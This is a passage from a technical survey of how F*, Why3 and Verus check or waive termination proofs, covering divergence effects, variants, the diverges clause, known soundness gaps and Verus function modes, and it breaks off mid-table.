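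F*'s tutorial has a good example in an interpreter for a small programming language. One construct, `Repeat e p`, evaluates `e` to a number n and runs the program `p` that many times. The function `run` interprets a program with the measure `%[p; 0]`, and its helper `run_repeat` handles the repetition with `%[p; 1; n]`:

| Call | Caller's measure | Callee's measure | Why it is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
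| `run (Repeat e p)` to `run_repeat p n` | (Repeat e p, 0) | (p, 1, n) | p is a component of Repeat e p |
| `run_repeat p n` to `run p` | (p, 1, n) | (p, 0) | 0 precedes 1 |
| `run_repeat p n` to `run_repeat p (n-1)` | (p, 1, n) | (p, 1, n − 1) | n falls |

The number n can be as large as the interpreted program makes it, because the program has already become smaller by the time n first appears.

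### A measure that needs a proof of its own

Coq, a proof assistant, checks termination using the syntax of the recursive call. F* uses a solver instead, which can use any available fact about the program. Swamy and colleagues show the benefit with substitution in the lambda calculus, a minimal language of variables, functions and function applications.

The function `subst e s` replaces each variable in the term `e` with the term that `s` assigns to it. Each variable is a number that identifies the function that binds it, counting outward through the enclosing functions. When `subst` enters a function body, it must therefore first renumber the variables in the terms that `s` supplies, which it does by calling itself on those terms. They are not parts of `e` and can be larger than `e`, so `e` alone does not work as a termination measure.

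The recursion still ends, because the extra calls only rename variables. The measure that captures this has three components:

1. 0 if `e` is a variable, and 1 otherwise;
2. 0 if `s` only renames variables, and 1 otherwise;
3. the term `e` itself.

`subst` makes the renumbering call only when it is processing a function term, so component 1 starts at 1 and cannot rise. If `s` is not a renaming, component 2 falls from 1 to 0, because the new call substitutes with a renaming. If `s` is a renaming, the term it supplies to the new call is a variable, so component 1 falls to 0.

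The remaining recursive calls go to parts of `e`. If the part is a variable, component 1 decreases. Otherwise, component 3 decreases, and component 2 must stay the same. The termination proof therefore needs the fact that renumbering a renaming gives another renaming, which Swamy and colleagues supply through a postcondition on `subst`. As with McCarthy's 91 function, the proof relies on a fact about the function's result.

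### Opting out with Dv

F*'s *Divergence, or Non-Termination* introduces `Dv` with the Collatz sequence, the same open problem as in Dafny's `hail`. This version is slightly condensed:

```
let rec collatz (n:pos) : Dv (list pos)
  = if n = 1 then [1]
    else n :: collatz (if n % 2 = 0
                       then n / 2
                       else 3 * n + 1)
```

Called on 3, `collatz` returns the list 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Because the function is labelled `Dv`, F* does not check that a measure decreases at each recursive call. Without that label, F* would treat `collatz` as total, try `n` as the measure, and fail on the step from 3 to 10, where `n` increases.

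All the other checks remain in force, so the result type can still carry a specification:

```
Dv (l:list pos{Cons? l /\ last l == 1})
```

This type guarantees that if the function returns, its result is a non-empty list ending in 1. F* proves this by checking both branches. The base case returns `[1]`, and the other branch puts `n` in front of the recursive call's result, which ends in 1 according to its type. If the base case returned an empty list, F* would reject the function.

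A more precise type does not help with divergence. The tutorial defines a total function `collatz_spec n l` that tests whether `l` is the complete Collatz sequence from `n`. It terminates because it recurses on the list, which gets shorter. `collatz` meets the type `Dv (l:list pos{collatz_spec n l})`, but so does this:

```
let rec bogus (n:pos)
  : Dv (l:list pos{collatz_spec n l})
  = bogus n
```

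`bogus` never returns, so it cannot return a wrong list. A caller who sees only the type cannot tell the two functions apart.

`Dv` belongs to a small family of names, which differ in how the programmer writes the specification:

| Guarantee | Result type only | With pre- and postcondition | Primitive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | `Tot` | `Pure` | `PURE` |
| Returns, ghost code only | `GTot` | `Ghost` | `GHOST` |
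| May diverge | `Dv` | `Div` | `DIV` |

The primitive forms take a function that maps each desired postcondition to a precondition sufficient for it. F* treats `Dv t` as equivalent to

DIV t (fun post -> forall x. post x).

Nothing is known about the result except that it has type `t`, so a caller must prove `post` for every value of that type to conclude that the result satisfies it. `Tot` has the same definition with `PURE` in place of `DIV`. According to Swamy and colleagues, the two primitive effects use identical specifications, but F* interprets them as total correctness for `PURE` and partial correctness for `DIV`.

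`Dv` marks a function as lacking a termination proof, though the function may still terminate on every input. Swamy and colleagues use it for an evaluator of simply typed lambda terms. Evaluating such terms always terminates, and they prove this elsewhere, but the proofs take far more work than writing the evaluator.

### Why dv_false is not a proof

In F*, a total value of type `False` would be a proof of a falsehood. A divergent function can have that return type without difficulty:

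```
let rec dv_false () : Dv False = dv_false ()
```

The obvious next step is to turn it into a proof. Here are the tutorial's two attempts, rewritten as functions:

```
let cast () : Tot False = dv_false ()

let zero () : Tot (y:int{y == 0})
  = dv_false (); 1
```

F* rejects both. The second fails only because its declared effect is wrong. Its refinement holds, since F* may assume `False` after the call to `dv_false`, and 1 = 0 follows from `False`. When one computation follows another, F* gives the sequence the least effect that includes both. In the order of effects, `Tot < Dv`, so the sequence has the effect `Dv` even though it ends in a constant. F* converts `Tot` to `Dv` automatically, but never `Dv` to `Tot`. If `zero` declared the effect `Dv`, F* would accept it, and this would be harmless because execution never reaches the 1.

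The automatic conversion lets `collatz` use ordinary total arithmetic without annotations. It also makes propagation less visible than in Dafny. F* infers the effect of a nonrecursive function whose author writes no result type, so

```
let start n = collatz n
```

has the effect `Dv` although those letters appear nowhere in the line. The inferred type shows it, and a caller declared as `Tot` still gets an error.

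A function also keeps the label when a program stores it in a variable or a data structure. The type `int -> Dv int` is different from `int -> int`, whereas Dafny's function types don't make this distinction. *SteelCore* (2021), which builds a logic for concurrent programs on top of F*, describes `a -> Dv b` as an abstract type from the viewpoint of the logical core. Total code can store such a function and pass it along, but cannot call it.

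Swamy and colleagues proved the separation for simplified models of F*. They proved partial correctness for a core language with effects, and consistency and normalization for its pure fragment. Normalization means that pure terms can be evaluated to a final value. These theorems cover the design of F* but not its implementation or the solver it uses.

### Why a separate lemma cannot describe Dv code

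F* programmers can attach a property to a total function in two ways. They can put it into the function's type, or they can prove it afterwards in a lemma, as with `partition`. For `Dv` functions only the type is available. F* does not even accept the statement of this lemma:

```
val collatz_property (n:pos)
  : Lemma (last (collatz n) == 1)
```

The formula makes sense only if `collatz n` returns a list for every `n`, and nobody knows whether it does. Specifications must be total, so F* reports that it expected a pure expression and got one with the effect `DIV`.

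The restriction makes divergent code harder to reuse. If the type omits a property, a later user cannot prove it separately and has to change the type and verify the body again. A precise predicate in the type reduces the problem. For example, `collatz_spec` is total, so users can prove lemmas about it, such as that every list satisfying it ends in 1. These lemmas then apply to any list that a call returns.

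### Recursive types and universes

A program can also run forever without any recursive function. F* prevents this in total code with restrictions on types, and relaxes two of them for `Dv` code.

One is strict positivity. It forbids a type from appearing to the left of an arrow inside one of its own constructors. This type breaks the rule, but F* accepts it because the arrow leads to `Dv`:

```
noeq type knot =
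  | Knot : (knot -> Dv False) -> knot

let pull (k:knot) : Dv False
  = let Knot g = k in g k

let forever () : Dv False = pull (Knot pull)
```

The call `pull (Knot pull)` unpacks the stored function, which is `pull`, and applies it to the same `Knot pull`. This repeats the original call, so evaluation never terminates. Neither function uses `rec`, so there is no recursive call whose measure F* could check. With `Tot` in place of `Dv`, `forever ()` would be a proof of `False`. As written, its type allows divergence, so the logic is safe. Dafny rejects the corresponding datatype.

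Such types are useful for modelling dynamically typed languages, where a value can be a function on all values. The tutorial defines one, `dyn`, with a constructor that holds a function of type `dyn -> Dv dyn`, and translates the untyped lambda calculus into it. F* with `Dv` can therefore express any computation that a general-purpose language can.

The tutorial also defines a function `fix` that adds recursion to this embedded language, and its type shows that the position of the label matters:

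```
let rec fix (step:(dyn -> Dv dyn) -> dyn -> Dv dyn)
            (arg:dyn)
  : Dv dyn
  = step (fix step) arg
```

Removing `arg` would make `fix` hang on every call, even though the parameter looks redundant because both sides of the definition end in it. F* evaluates arguments before it calls a function. With `arg`, `fix step` still lacks its last argument, so it returns a function immediately. Without `arg`, evaluating `fix step` would first require the value of `fix step`, so the program would never call `step`. F* still accepts the shortened version once the programmer adds a second `Dv` to mark that `fix step` itself may diverge.

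The other restriction concerns universes, the numbered levels into which F* sorts types so that no type can contain itself. A total function that returns a type from level a belongs to level a + 1, but a `Dv` function that does so belongs to level 0, whatever a is. Total code can never run the `Dv` function to obtain the type, so the circular definitions that the levels prevent cannot enter the logic this way.

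### The leak at top level

The separation between `Tot` and `Dv` has one documented gap. A module can define a constant by running an effectful computation:

```
let inconsistent : False = forever ()
```

F* accepts this with a warning that top-level definitions must be total. `inconsistent` is then a name of type `False`, and referring to a name has no computational effect, so the `Dv` label is lost. The constant can prove any assertion, and the tutorial uses it to prove `assert false`.

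The program would hang if it evaluated the definition, but F* uses the constant's type in proofs without running it. This causes the same inconsistency that Dafny prevents by banning `decreases *` on lemmas, whereas F* only issues a warning.

F* issues a warning rather than an error because top-level effects have ordinary uses, such as setting up a module's state or starting the main function. Many are harmless. For example, a constant defined as `collatz 27` triggers the warning, but the computation reaches 1 after 111 steps, so the constant has the value its type describes. A computation that never returns is dangerous, but F* cannot distinguish it from a harmless one, so someone has to examine each warning by hand before relying on the module's proofs.

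### State and exceptions include divergence

`Dv` is one of several F* effects that don't require a termination proof. Swamy and colleagues state that by default only `PURE` and `GHOST` guarantee termination, and every other effect includes divergence. They order the default effects from `PURE` to `DIV`, then to `STATE` (memory) and `EXN` (exceptions), and then to `ALL`, which includes everything. Because `DIV` lies below `STATE`, a stateful function may call a divergent one.

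F* programmers usually write stateful functions with `ST`, which is `STATE` with a precondition and a postcondition. The function that promises 42 and never returns then looks like this:

```
let rec answer (r:ref int)
  : ST int (requires fun h -> h `contains` r)
           (ensures fun h0 x h1 -> x == 42)
  = answer r
```

Choosing a state effect in F* waives the termination proof. F* then requires no measure, and it can prove a recursive function's postcondition by assuming that the recursive call satisfies it. The function's type looks like any other stateful contract, with no marker such as Dafny's `decreases *` or F*'s `Dv`.

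The default suits mutable memory, which can create recursion by itself, as in the Dafny example with a function-valued field.

F*'s lecture slides give only the total reading of a stateful specification, in which the computation is guaranteed to reduce to a value and a final state. *SteelCore* gives the partial reading for its own state effect, `MST`, in which a computation either diverges or returns a value in a final state that satisfies the postcondition. The same specification can have either reading, and an attribute in the effect's declaration selects one.

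The same applies to `ML`, the unrestricted effect for code in the style of the ML languages, which is an instance of `ALL`. It also applies to `Stack` and `ST` in Low*, the part of F* that compiles to C, since both build on a state effect. Effect definitions can change between library versions, and a short function settles any doubtful case:

```
let rec probe ()
  : Stack unit (requires fun _ -> True)
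               (ensures fun _ _ _ -> False)
  = probe ()
```

If F* accepts `probe`, the effect does not guarantee termination, because if the effect were total, F* would compare `()` with itself and reject the call.

### Pulse

Pulse is a language embedded in F* for programs that change memory and run in parallel. It has `while` loops, and its ordinary functions have the computation type `stt`. F*'s *Loops & Recursion* describes Pulse's logic as designed for partial correctness by default and demonstrates this with a faulty countdown. The contract requires the memory cell `x` to hold 0 when the function returns. The loop stops if `x` is 0 and otherwise adds 1 where it should subtract 1. The function returns at once if `x` starts at 0, but if `x` starts at 3, it counts 4, 5, 6 and never stops. F* accepts the function because the loop can end only when `x` is 0.

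A less contrived mistake has the same result. The tutorial multiplies x by y with this loop, shown here without its memory annotations:

```
while (ctr < x)
  invariant ctr <= x /\ acc == ctr * y
{ acc := acc + y; ctr := ctr + 1 }
```

If a programmer deletes the two assignments, the invariant still holds because nothing changes. After the loop, `ctr` would equal `x`, so the postcondition `acc == x * y` still follows. The program therefore verifies, but it hangs for every positive `x`. A measure of `x - ctr` would expose the error.

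Pulse loops in the tutorial have a guard, an invariant and a body, but no clause for a termination measure. The tutorial's examples of recursive Pulse functions, declared with `fn rec`, have no measure either. The tutorial lists a terminating logic for general sequential programs as a plan. Pulse ghost code does always terminate, as does atomic code, which performs a single indivisible step.

Even if every loop in a Pulse program had a decreasing measure, concurrency would still be a reason for partial correctness. Two threads deadlock if each holds a lock that the other needs, and then neither returns. Microsoft Research's *OPLSS2021.ParDiv*, a small F* model of parallel programs, uses `Dv` for what follows each atomic step. The stated reason is lock operations. A companion file contains a version with total correctness.

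### What this means for verified libraries

Much verified F* code is stateful, because fast network and cryptographic code updates buffers in place. One example is EverParse, a library for parsing binary message formats. F*'s lecture slides define EverParse's validators as `ST` functions that read an input buffer. The contract requires a validator to return a position in the buffer if the message is well formed and an error code otherwise. Under partial correctness, a validator that hung on one malformed message would still meet this contract, and an attacker could send that message.

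The slides show no sign of such a fault. The generated C code for the first message of a TLS 1.3 connection calls one validator per field, in a fixed sequence. But some fields hold variable-length lists, so the validators or the code they call must loop or recurse, and the `ST` type alone does not show that this repetition terminates.

In HACL*, a cryptographic library written in F* and compiled to C, correctness for a function with a Low* state effect likewise means that any output it produces matches the mathematical specification. The specification may be a total F* function with its own termination proof, but that proof does not establish that the stateful code terminates, as the emptied multiplication loop shows. Cryptographic loops usually run for a fixed number of rounds or once per block of input, so a reviewer can often confirm termination by reading them.

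A developer who wants F* to prove termination can keep the recursion in total code and pass the memory as an ordinary value. In the tutorial's interpreter, for example, `run` takes the current memory as an argument and returns the new one, so F* can prove that `run` terminates on every program in the interpreter's small language. However, `run` no longer updates memory in place, which is usually the reason for writing stateful code.

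## Why3: variants, the diverges clause and the attribute that drops the check

Why3 programmers write the termination measure in a `variant` clause and waive the proof with a `diverges` clause. Why3 infers divergence as an effect and tracks it through calls, as F* does, and the programmer declares it in the contract, as in Dafny. If a function may not terminate and has no `diverges` clause, Why3, unlike F* and Dafny, accepts it with a warning and adds a proof obligation that is false. The `[@vc:divergent]` attribute removes this obligation without changing the contract.

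Why3's programming language, WhyML, is related to the ML languages and has mutable variables. The manual's chapter *The VC Generators* describes how Why3 generates one logical goal, `f'VC`, for each function `f`. The goal is that the precondition implies a formula computed from the body and the postcondition. Users can split this goal into labelled parts and try different provers on each.

### Loop variants

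Paskevich (2026), in *Verification Conditions*, a talk by one of Why3's developers, gives the textbook formula for a loop with condition t, invariant J and body e:

WP(while t do e, Q) = J ∧ ∀x. (J → if t then WP(e, J) else Q)

WP stands for weakest precondition, the condition that must hold before some code runs for Q to hold after it. The x stands for the variables the loop changes. This formula covers only partial correctness, so the endless `answer` function satisfies it too.

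A variant adds one more condition at the end of each pass. For an integer variant with value v₀ at the start of the pass and v at the end, it is

0 ≤ v₀ and v < v₀.

Only the variant's old value has to be nonnegative, so Why3, like Dafny, accepts the loop whose measure runs 11, 6, 1, −4, which F* rejects.

The WhyML reference for version 1.8.2, Debian's *syntaxref.rst*, has a good example in exponentiation by squaring. This version is for integers, with some names and details changed:

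```
let fast_exp (b k: int) : int
  requires { k >= 0 }
  ensures  { result = exp b k }
= let ref r = 1 in
  let ref p = b in
  let ref q = k in
  while q > 0 do
    invariant { q >= 0 }
    invariant { r * exp p q = exp b k }
    variant   { q }
    if mod q 2 > 0 then r <- r * p;
    q <- div q 2;
    p <- p * p
  done;
  r
```

Here `exp` is the slow definition, which multiplies by `b` once for each unit of `k`. The original works for any type with an associative multiplication and a neutral element. The loop computes 3 to the power 13 like this:

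| After pass | q | r | p | r · p^q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 13 | 1 | 3 | 3^13 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3^13 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 81 | 3^13 |
| 3 | 1 | 243 | 6,561 | 3^13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,594,323 | 43,046,721 | 3^13 |

For the variant, the prover must show that 0 ≤ q and that q divided by 2, rounded down, is less than q. Both follow from the loop condition q > 0. In saved proof sessions such as Debian's *why3session.xml*, this part of the goal has the label "loop variant decrease".

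If the programmer had written `while q >= 0`, the loop would never end, because once q reaches 0, halving leaves it at 0 and r stays the same. Both invariants would still hold after every pass. The postcondition could also still be proved, because leaving the loop would require q < 0, which contradicts the first invariant. The only obligation for this loop that would fail is that the variant decreases.

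A `for` loop over a range of integers does not accept a variant. It computes its bounds before the first pass and the body cannot assign to the index, so the loop itself makes finitely many passes. Why3 expands a "for each" loop into a `while true` loop that gets each element from an iterator and stops when the iterator raises the exception `Done`. The expansion does not guarantee that the iterator runs out, so the programmer has to supply a variant.

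### Recursive functions and datatypes

Recursive functions take the same clause. As in Dafny and F*, a component of a datatype value is smaller than the whole, even when the two have different types. The reference uses this for a pair of functions that count the nodes of a tree, given here with other names:

```
type tree   = Node elt forest
with forest = Empty | Cons tree forest

let rec nodes (t: tree) : int
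  variant { t }
= match t with
  | Node _ kids -> 1 + nodes_in kids
  end
with nodes_in (ts: forest) : int
  variant { ts }
= match ts with
  | Empty        -> 0
  | Cons hd rest -> nodes hd + nodes_in rest
  end
```

In the first call, the forest `kids` is a component of the tree `t`. In the other two calls, the arguments are the tree and the forest inside a `Cons`. Neither function needs a numeric measure.

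Lemma functions are recursive functions that serve as proofs, like Dafny's lemmas. One of the two that `fast_exp` relies on, again for integers, is:

```
let rec lemma exp_add (b i j: int)
  requires { i >= 0 /\ j >= 0 }
  ensures  { exp b (i + j) = exp b i * exp b j }
  variant  { i }
= if i > 0 then exp_add b (i - 1) j
```

The variant rules out the circular call `exp_add b i j`. Why3 has inferred variants for some lemma functions since version 1.1.0, according to the release notes in Debian's package. The same release gave range types, which model machine integers, a default order for variants. Creusot, a Rust verifier built on Why3, relies on Why3 to check its variants, according to its guide.

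### Several terms in one variant

A variant with several terms uses lexicographic order. LMF's *ex4 f91*, a 2026 exercise from the laboratory where Paskevich works, asks students for such a variant. The program computes McCarthy's 91 function with a loop in place of nested calls, and `e` counts the applications still to be done. Here is the program, slightly rearranged, with a variant that works:

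```
let f91 (start: int) : int
= let ref n = start in
  let ref e = 1 in
  while e > 0 do
    variant { 101 - n + 10 * e, e }
    if n <= 100 then begin
      e <- e + 1;
      n <- n + 11
    end else begin
      e <- e - 1;
      n <- n - 10
    end
  done;
  n
```

When n is above 100, the first term keeps its value, because the two changes cancel, and `e` falls. Otherwise the first term falls by 1 and `e` may rise. In that case n is at most 100 and `e` at least 1, so the first term is at least 11 before it falls, as the order requires. From 99, the loop runs as follows:

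| n | e | 101 − n + 10e | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 12 | |
| 110 | 2 | 11 | first term |
| 100 | 1 | 11 | e |
| 111 | 2 | 10 | first term |
| 101 | 1 | 10 | e |
| 91 | 0 | 10 | e |

Unlike the recursive version, the loop needs no postcondition to prove termination, because the remaining work depends only on `n` and `e`.

### A relation that is not well-founded

Programmers can replace the default order with their own relation by writing `variant { t with rel }`. For a counter that climbs to 100, the relation could make y smaller than x whenever x < y ≤ 100. No chain can descend forever in this order, because its numbers would have to climb past 100. Without "y ≤ 100", the chain 1, 2, 3 and so on descends forever, and any loop that counts upward satisfies its variant.

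This mistake can do more damage than an endless loop, as issue 57 shows in the tracker of Inria, the French research institute that hosts Why3's development. Inria's *Variants and soundness guarantees* contains a program of this form:

```
predicate p (a b: int) = true

let rec function foo (k: int) : int
  ensures { false }
  variant { k with p }
= foo k

goal g: false
```

The relation `p` holds between any two values, so the variant counts as decreasing even though the argument stays the same. `foo` therefore proves `false` by the same circular argument as the Dafny lemma `Bad`. Declaring `foo` with `let rec function` also makes it available in specifications, so Why3 can use its contract as a fact elsewhere, and `g` follows from it.

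The issue refers to a rule of thumb that a Why3 file is sound if it contains no `axiom` and no `val`, which declares a function whose contract Why3 assumes without checking a body. `foo` uses neither. The issue proposes either extending the rule to exclude custom relations or making Why3 require a proof that each relation is well-founded. The grammar for version 1.8.2 calls the relation a "WF-order", but that name alone doesn't enforce well-foundedness. Running the program above shows whether a given installation requires the proof. If Why3 proves `g`, it accepts custom relations without that proof, and a reviewer should check each one as carefully as an axiom.

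Inria's *Unsound termination check* describes a smaller hole, which involves no custom relation:

```
let rec function f () : unit = f ()
let main () = f ()
```

Why3 treated `f` as terminating although `f` calls itself with the same argument, and then translated it into an OCaml program that loops. Nothing marks `f` as non-terminating, and the programmer had not opted out of the termination check. The example does not prove anything false, because `f` has no postcondition. Running Why3 on these two lines will show whether an installed version still has the fault.

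### `diverges` records a possibility

The clause dates from version 0.83, of March 2014. It goes in the contract, next to the postcondition:

```
let answer () : int
  diverges
  ensures { result = 42 }
= while true do () done;
  0
```

Why3 accepts this function. Paskevich explains in a commit message that the `diverges` clause, like any other effect annotation, records only that something may happen. A function with this clause may still return every time.

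Why3 compares the clause with the effect that it infers from the body. A later commit by Paskevich specifies what a missing clause costs, and together the two messages give these rules:

| Inferred effect | Without `diverges` | With `diverges` |
|---|---|---|
| terminates | accepted | error |
| may diverge | warning, and a subgoal `false` | accepted |

The subgoal appears at the loop or call responsible, with the explanation "termination". Why3 reports an error for an unneeded `diverges` clause, whereas Dafny accepts an unneeded `decreases *` on a method. Because of this error, a `diverges` clause in a verified Why3 file always indicates a real gap in the termination argument.

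Why3 infers whether a function may diverge from annotations, without analyzing what its loops do. Debian's *while_loop_ref.mlw*, a test file for version 1.8.2, sets `x` to 0 and adds 1 as long as `x` is at most 100. The loop stops after 101 passes, but it has no variant, so the function is marked `diverges`. If the programmer added the variant `101 - !x`, the `diverges` clause would cause an error and have to be removed.

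Because the extra subgoal sits at one point in the program, a prover can use everything known at that point. Usually that does not help, since `false` follows only from contradictory facts. In the next function, the facts do contradict each other:

```
let pick (n: int) : int
  requires { n >= 0 }
= if n < 0 then answer () else n
```

At the call to `answer`, the prover can assume both that n is negative and that n is nonnegative, so it can derive `false`. All of `pick`'s obligations therefore hold, and the warning is the only sign that the clause is missing. This result is correct because no run that satisfies the precondition reaches the call.

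### Callers, local functions and ghost code

The effect spreads from a function to its callers:

```
let next_answer () : int
  diverges
  ensures { result = 43 }
= answer () + 1
```

Without its `diverges` clause, `next_answer` would get a warning and a `false` subgoal at the call. The same rule then applies to the callers of `next_answer`. A missing star on a caller is an error in Dafny, whereas in Why3 it leaves the caller with an unproved goal. A programmer can ignore that goal and keep working, but cannot report the file as verified.

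One clause on an outer function covers everything defined inside it:

```
let first_above (n: int) : int
  diverges
= let rec step (k: int) : int =
    if k * k > n then k else step (k + 1)
  in
  step 0
```

This function finds the smallest natural number whose square exceeds n. The local function `step` has no variant, but it does not need its own `diverges` clause because the outer function's clause covers it. That clause also covers any other local function without a variant, including one added later by mistake. The programmer could avoid the clause by giving `step` the variant `n - k`, which is nonnegative whenever the recursion continues because k is never greater than its own square.

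Ghost code must not diverge, so Why3 rejects a ghost expression that calls `answer`. The API in the OCaml package `why3` defines the exception `GhostDivergence` for this error. Adding a `diverges` clause to the surrounding function doesn't help, because the restriction applies to the ghost expression itself. Lemma functions are also ghost code, so an author cannot replace the variant of `exp_add` with `diverges`.

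### How strict a missing clause should be

In version 0.83, a loop or recursive call without a variant and without `diverges` caused only a warning. Why3's developers later tried an outright error. Issue 123, Inria's *Divergence error message arrives too early*, shows what this did to people who wanted to run a program before proving it:

```
let f () =
  while false do () done;
  42
```

The user who filed the issue ran `why3 execute` on this function and expected 42. Why3 refused, reporting that the loop may diverge and the specification does not state this. The loop body can never run, so the loop terminates immediately. The user objected to having to "litter the code" with `diverges` or `variant` before testing it.

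The warning with a `false` subgoal addresses this objection. The function can still run because execution needs no proofs, and the missing variant matters only when someone tries to verify it. Why3 1.0 (June 2018) already worked this way, as the report on Jessie in issue 167 shows.

The same argument had arisen years earlier over Jessie, which translates annotated C programs into input for Why3. According to a December 2009 message on the mailing list of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, Jessie and Why, the predecessor of Why3, did not check termination for loops without a variant up to version 2.21. Some users complained that proving every goal could mislead them into thinking an incorrect program was correct. The developers decided to be "as defensive as possible" from version 2.22.

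The same strictness caused the problem reported in Inria's issue 167, *Can't fully prove a non-terminating function anymore*. The Jessie translator attached the attribute `W:diverges:N` to every function, whether or not it terminated. Why3 0.88 could prove a function with this attribute and the body `while true do () done`, but version 1.0 produced the goal `false` for the equivalent code.

A translator can't simply add `diverges` to every function, because Why3 reports an error if the function terminates. It would first have to infer, for each function, the same effect that Why3 infers. People who write WhyML by hand can read the error message and delete the clause, but a program that generates thousands of lines can't easily do so. The `[@vc:divergent]` attribute avoids this problem because a translator can attach it without asserting anything about the function.

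Issue 663, Inria's *Do not add an impossible goal for loop termination*, concerns surplus subgoals. Take a function without a clause:

```
let ask_ten () : unit =
  for i = 1 to 10 do
    let _ = answer () in ()
  done
```

Why3 was right to generate a `false` subgoal for the call to `answer`, but it added a second one for the `for` loop, which makes at most ten passes and can fail to terminate only because of that call. It also added one for a `while` loop with a variant if the loop's body could diverge, so a programmer could prove that the variant decreased and still see a termination failure reported for the loop.

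The issue proposes dropping both kinds of surplus subgoal. This would not let any more functions of this kind through, because the subgoal at the call is already unprovable, but it would point the programmer to the call instead of a loop that needs no repair. After splitting, `ask_ten` has two goals labelled "termination" if the installed version still generates the surplus subgoals, and one if it doesn't.

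### The attribute that drops the check

The manual gives `[@vc:divergent]` one line: it "disables generation of VC for termination", where VC stands for verification condition. Programmers attach it to an expression, usually the whole body. Inria's *Smoke detector triggered even without absurd*, an issue about a false alarm in Why3's search for contradictory assumptions, has an example of this form:

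```
let f () =
  [@vc:divergent]
  let ref count = 0 in
  while true do
    count <- count + 1;
    if count = 10 then break
  done;
  assert { count = 10 }
```

The loop ends on its tenth pass. It has neither a variant nor a `diverges` clause, and the attribute suppresses the `false` subgoal that Why3 would otherwise add. The assertion at the end still needs a proof. Another test file, Debian's *example_ternary.mlw*, uses the attribute on a loop that assigns a variable to itself. If that loop starts, it never stops because nothing in its condition changes, yet its contract is empty.

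Callers need to know whether a function with the attribute still has the divergence effect, and Why3's structure indicates that it does. The interface of version 1.1.1 stores divergence in the record of a function's effects, as `Total`, `Partial` or `Diverges`. That record belongs to the type system, as does the ban on ghost divergence. The attribute belongs to a later stage, the generation of proof obligations. OCaml's *package why3* lists `nt_attr`, whose name suggests "non-termination", among the generator's attributes. Disabling an obligation at that stage leaves the inferred effect in place.

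If so, a caller of `f` without a clause gets its own `false` subgoal, and ghost code cannot call `f`. A short file can confirm this:

```
let f () : unit =
  [@vc:divergent] while true do () done

let g () : unit = f ()
```

The goal for `f` should be provable and the goal for `g` should not. Replacing the body of `g` with `ghost (f ()); ()` should cause an error before any proof starts.

Even with the effect intact, the attribute hides more than the clause does, because a reader who looks only at the contract of `f` sees no `diverges`. The attribute can also be put on `g` and on every function above it in the call chain. If generated code has the attribute on every function, as in the Jessie port, proving all its goals may establish only partial correctness.

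Combining the attribute with a variant that does not decrease calls for more care. Such a function has a variant, so the type system has no reason to give it the divergence effect, and only the proof obligation can reveal the fault. The manual's wording is broad enough to cover that obligation as well. This lemma function tests it:

```
let rec lemma bad (n: int)
  variant { n }
  ensures { false }
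= [@vc:divergent] bad n
```

If Why3 accepts `bad`, the attribute can make the logic inconsistent, as the custom relation in issue 57 did. Until this is tested, it is safer not to use the attribute on lemma functions or anything else that specifications or ghost code can use.

### `partial` is about other effects

The keyword `partial` marks a program function whose execution can have observable effects that its specification leaves out. Despite its name, it is not a marker for partial correctness. Why3 does not allow such functions in ghost code. The keyword was introduced in version 1.1.0, released in October 2018.

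Debian's *partial.mlw* uses it for a random number generator, abridged here and with other variable names:

```
val partial random () : int

let partial main () =
  let a = random () in
  let b = random () in
  let (ghost c) = random () in
  a * b
```

The contract of `random` does not mention the hidden state that changes with every call. If the generator produces 5, 8 and 2, `main` returns 40. If the line for `c` came first, `a` would be 8 and `b` would be 2, and `main` would return 16. A compiler that erased a ghost call to `random` on that first line would change the result back to 40, although ghost code must never affect a result. Why3 allows the line as written because only the variable `c` is ghost. The call is ordinary code, and the compiler keeps it.

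The release notes state that programmers do not have to repeat `partial` on callers. The effect record has a value for `partial`, so Why3 can still track the effect through calls and keep those callers out of ghost code. By contrast, each caller of a `diverges` function has to declare `diverges` itself.

`partial` does not waive the termination proof. `Partial` and `Diverges` are separate values of the effect field, so a `let partial` function with an endless loop still needs a variant or a `diverges` clause.

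## Verus: a requirement for proofs and a lint for executable code

Verus checks termination more strictly in ghost code than in executable code. Recursive specification and proof functions must always have a termination measure. Executable loops and recursive functions also need one by default, but an attribute turns off that check. Callers of the affected code need no mark, unlike in Dafny, F* and Why3, where callers of a possibly divergent function are also treated as possibly divergent.

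### Spec, proof and exec functions

Verus programmers write specifications, proofs and executable code in Rust syntax and give each function a mode. A `spec fn` is a mathematical definition, a `proof fn` is a lemma, and a plain `fn` is exec code. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), in *Verus*, give the modes these rules:

| | spec | proof | exec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the compiled program | no | no | yes |
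| May call | spec | spec, proof | spec, proof, exec |
| Can change variables | no | yes | yes |
| Pre- and postconditions | no | yes | yes |
| Must terminate | yes | yes | no |

According to Verus' notes on attributes, exec code can call a spec or proof function only inside a proof block, which Verus erases before compilation.

The paper's first example computes Fibonacci numbers and uses all three modes. Here are its definition and its lemma, in current syntax and with the lemma's name shortened:

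```
spec fn fibo(n: nat) -> nat
    decreases n
{
    if n == 0 { 0 }
    else if n == 1 { 1 }
    else { fibo((n - 2) as nat) + fibo((n - 1) as nat) }
}

proof fn monotonic(i: nat, j: nat)
    requires i <= j
    ensures fibo(i) <= fibo(j)
    decreases j - i
{
    if (i < 2 && j < 2) || i == j {
    } else if i == j - 1 {
        reveal_with_fuel(fibo, 2);
        monotonic(i, (j - 1) as nat);
    } else {
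        monotonic(i, (j - 1) as nat);
        monotonic(i, (j - 2) as nat);
    }
}
```

Verus treats the body of `fibo` as an equation, so accepting a careless definition such as `bogus` would add a false equation. In `monotonic`, the measure `j - i` rules out a circular proof like Dafny's `Bad`. For i = 2 and j = 5, the measure is 3, and it is 2 and 1 in the two recursive calls.

The line with `reveal_with_fuel` concerns a different process that could run forever, the solver's unfolding of definitions. Each time the solver replaces a call to `fibo` with the function's body, it gets two new calls to replace. If the argument is unknown, this could continue forever, even though `fibo` terminates on every number. Verus therefore limits how deeply the solver may unfold a definition, by default to one level. In Verus' guide, the example function `triangle(n)` adds up the numbers to n. The solver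 can prove `triangle(0) == 0` with the default limit, but it cannot prove `triangle(10) == 55` in one step until the programmer raises the limit to 11.

### The order behind the measure

Verus compares measures with a built-in order. Verus' *decreases_to!*, a page of the guide's reference, lists what the order permits:

| Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|
| an integer x | an integer y with x > y ≥ 0 |
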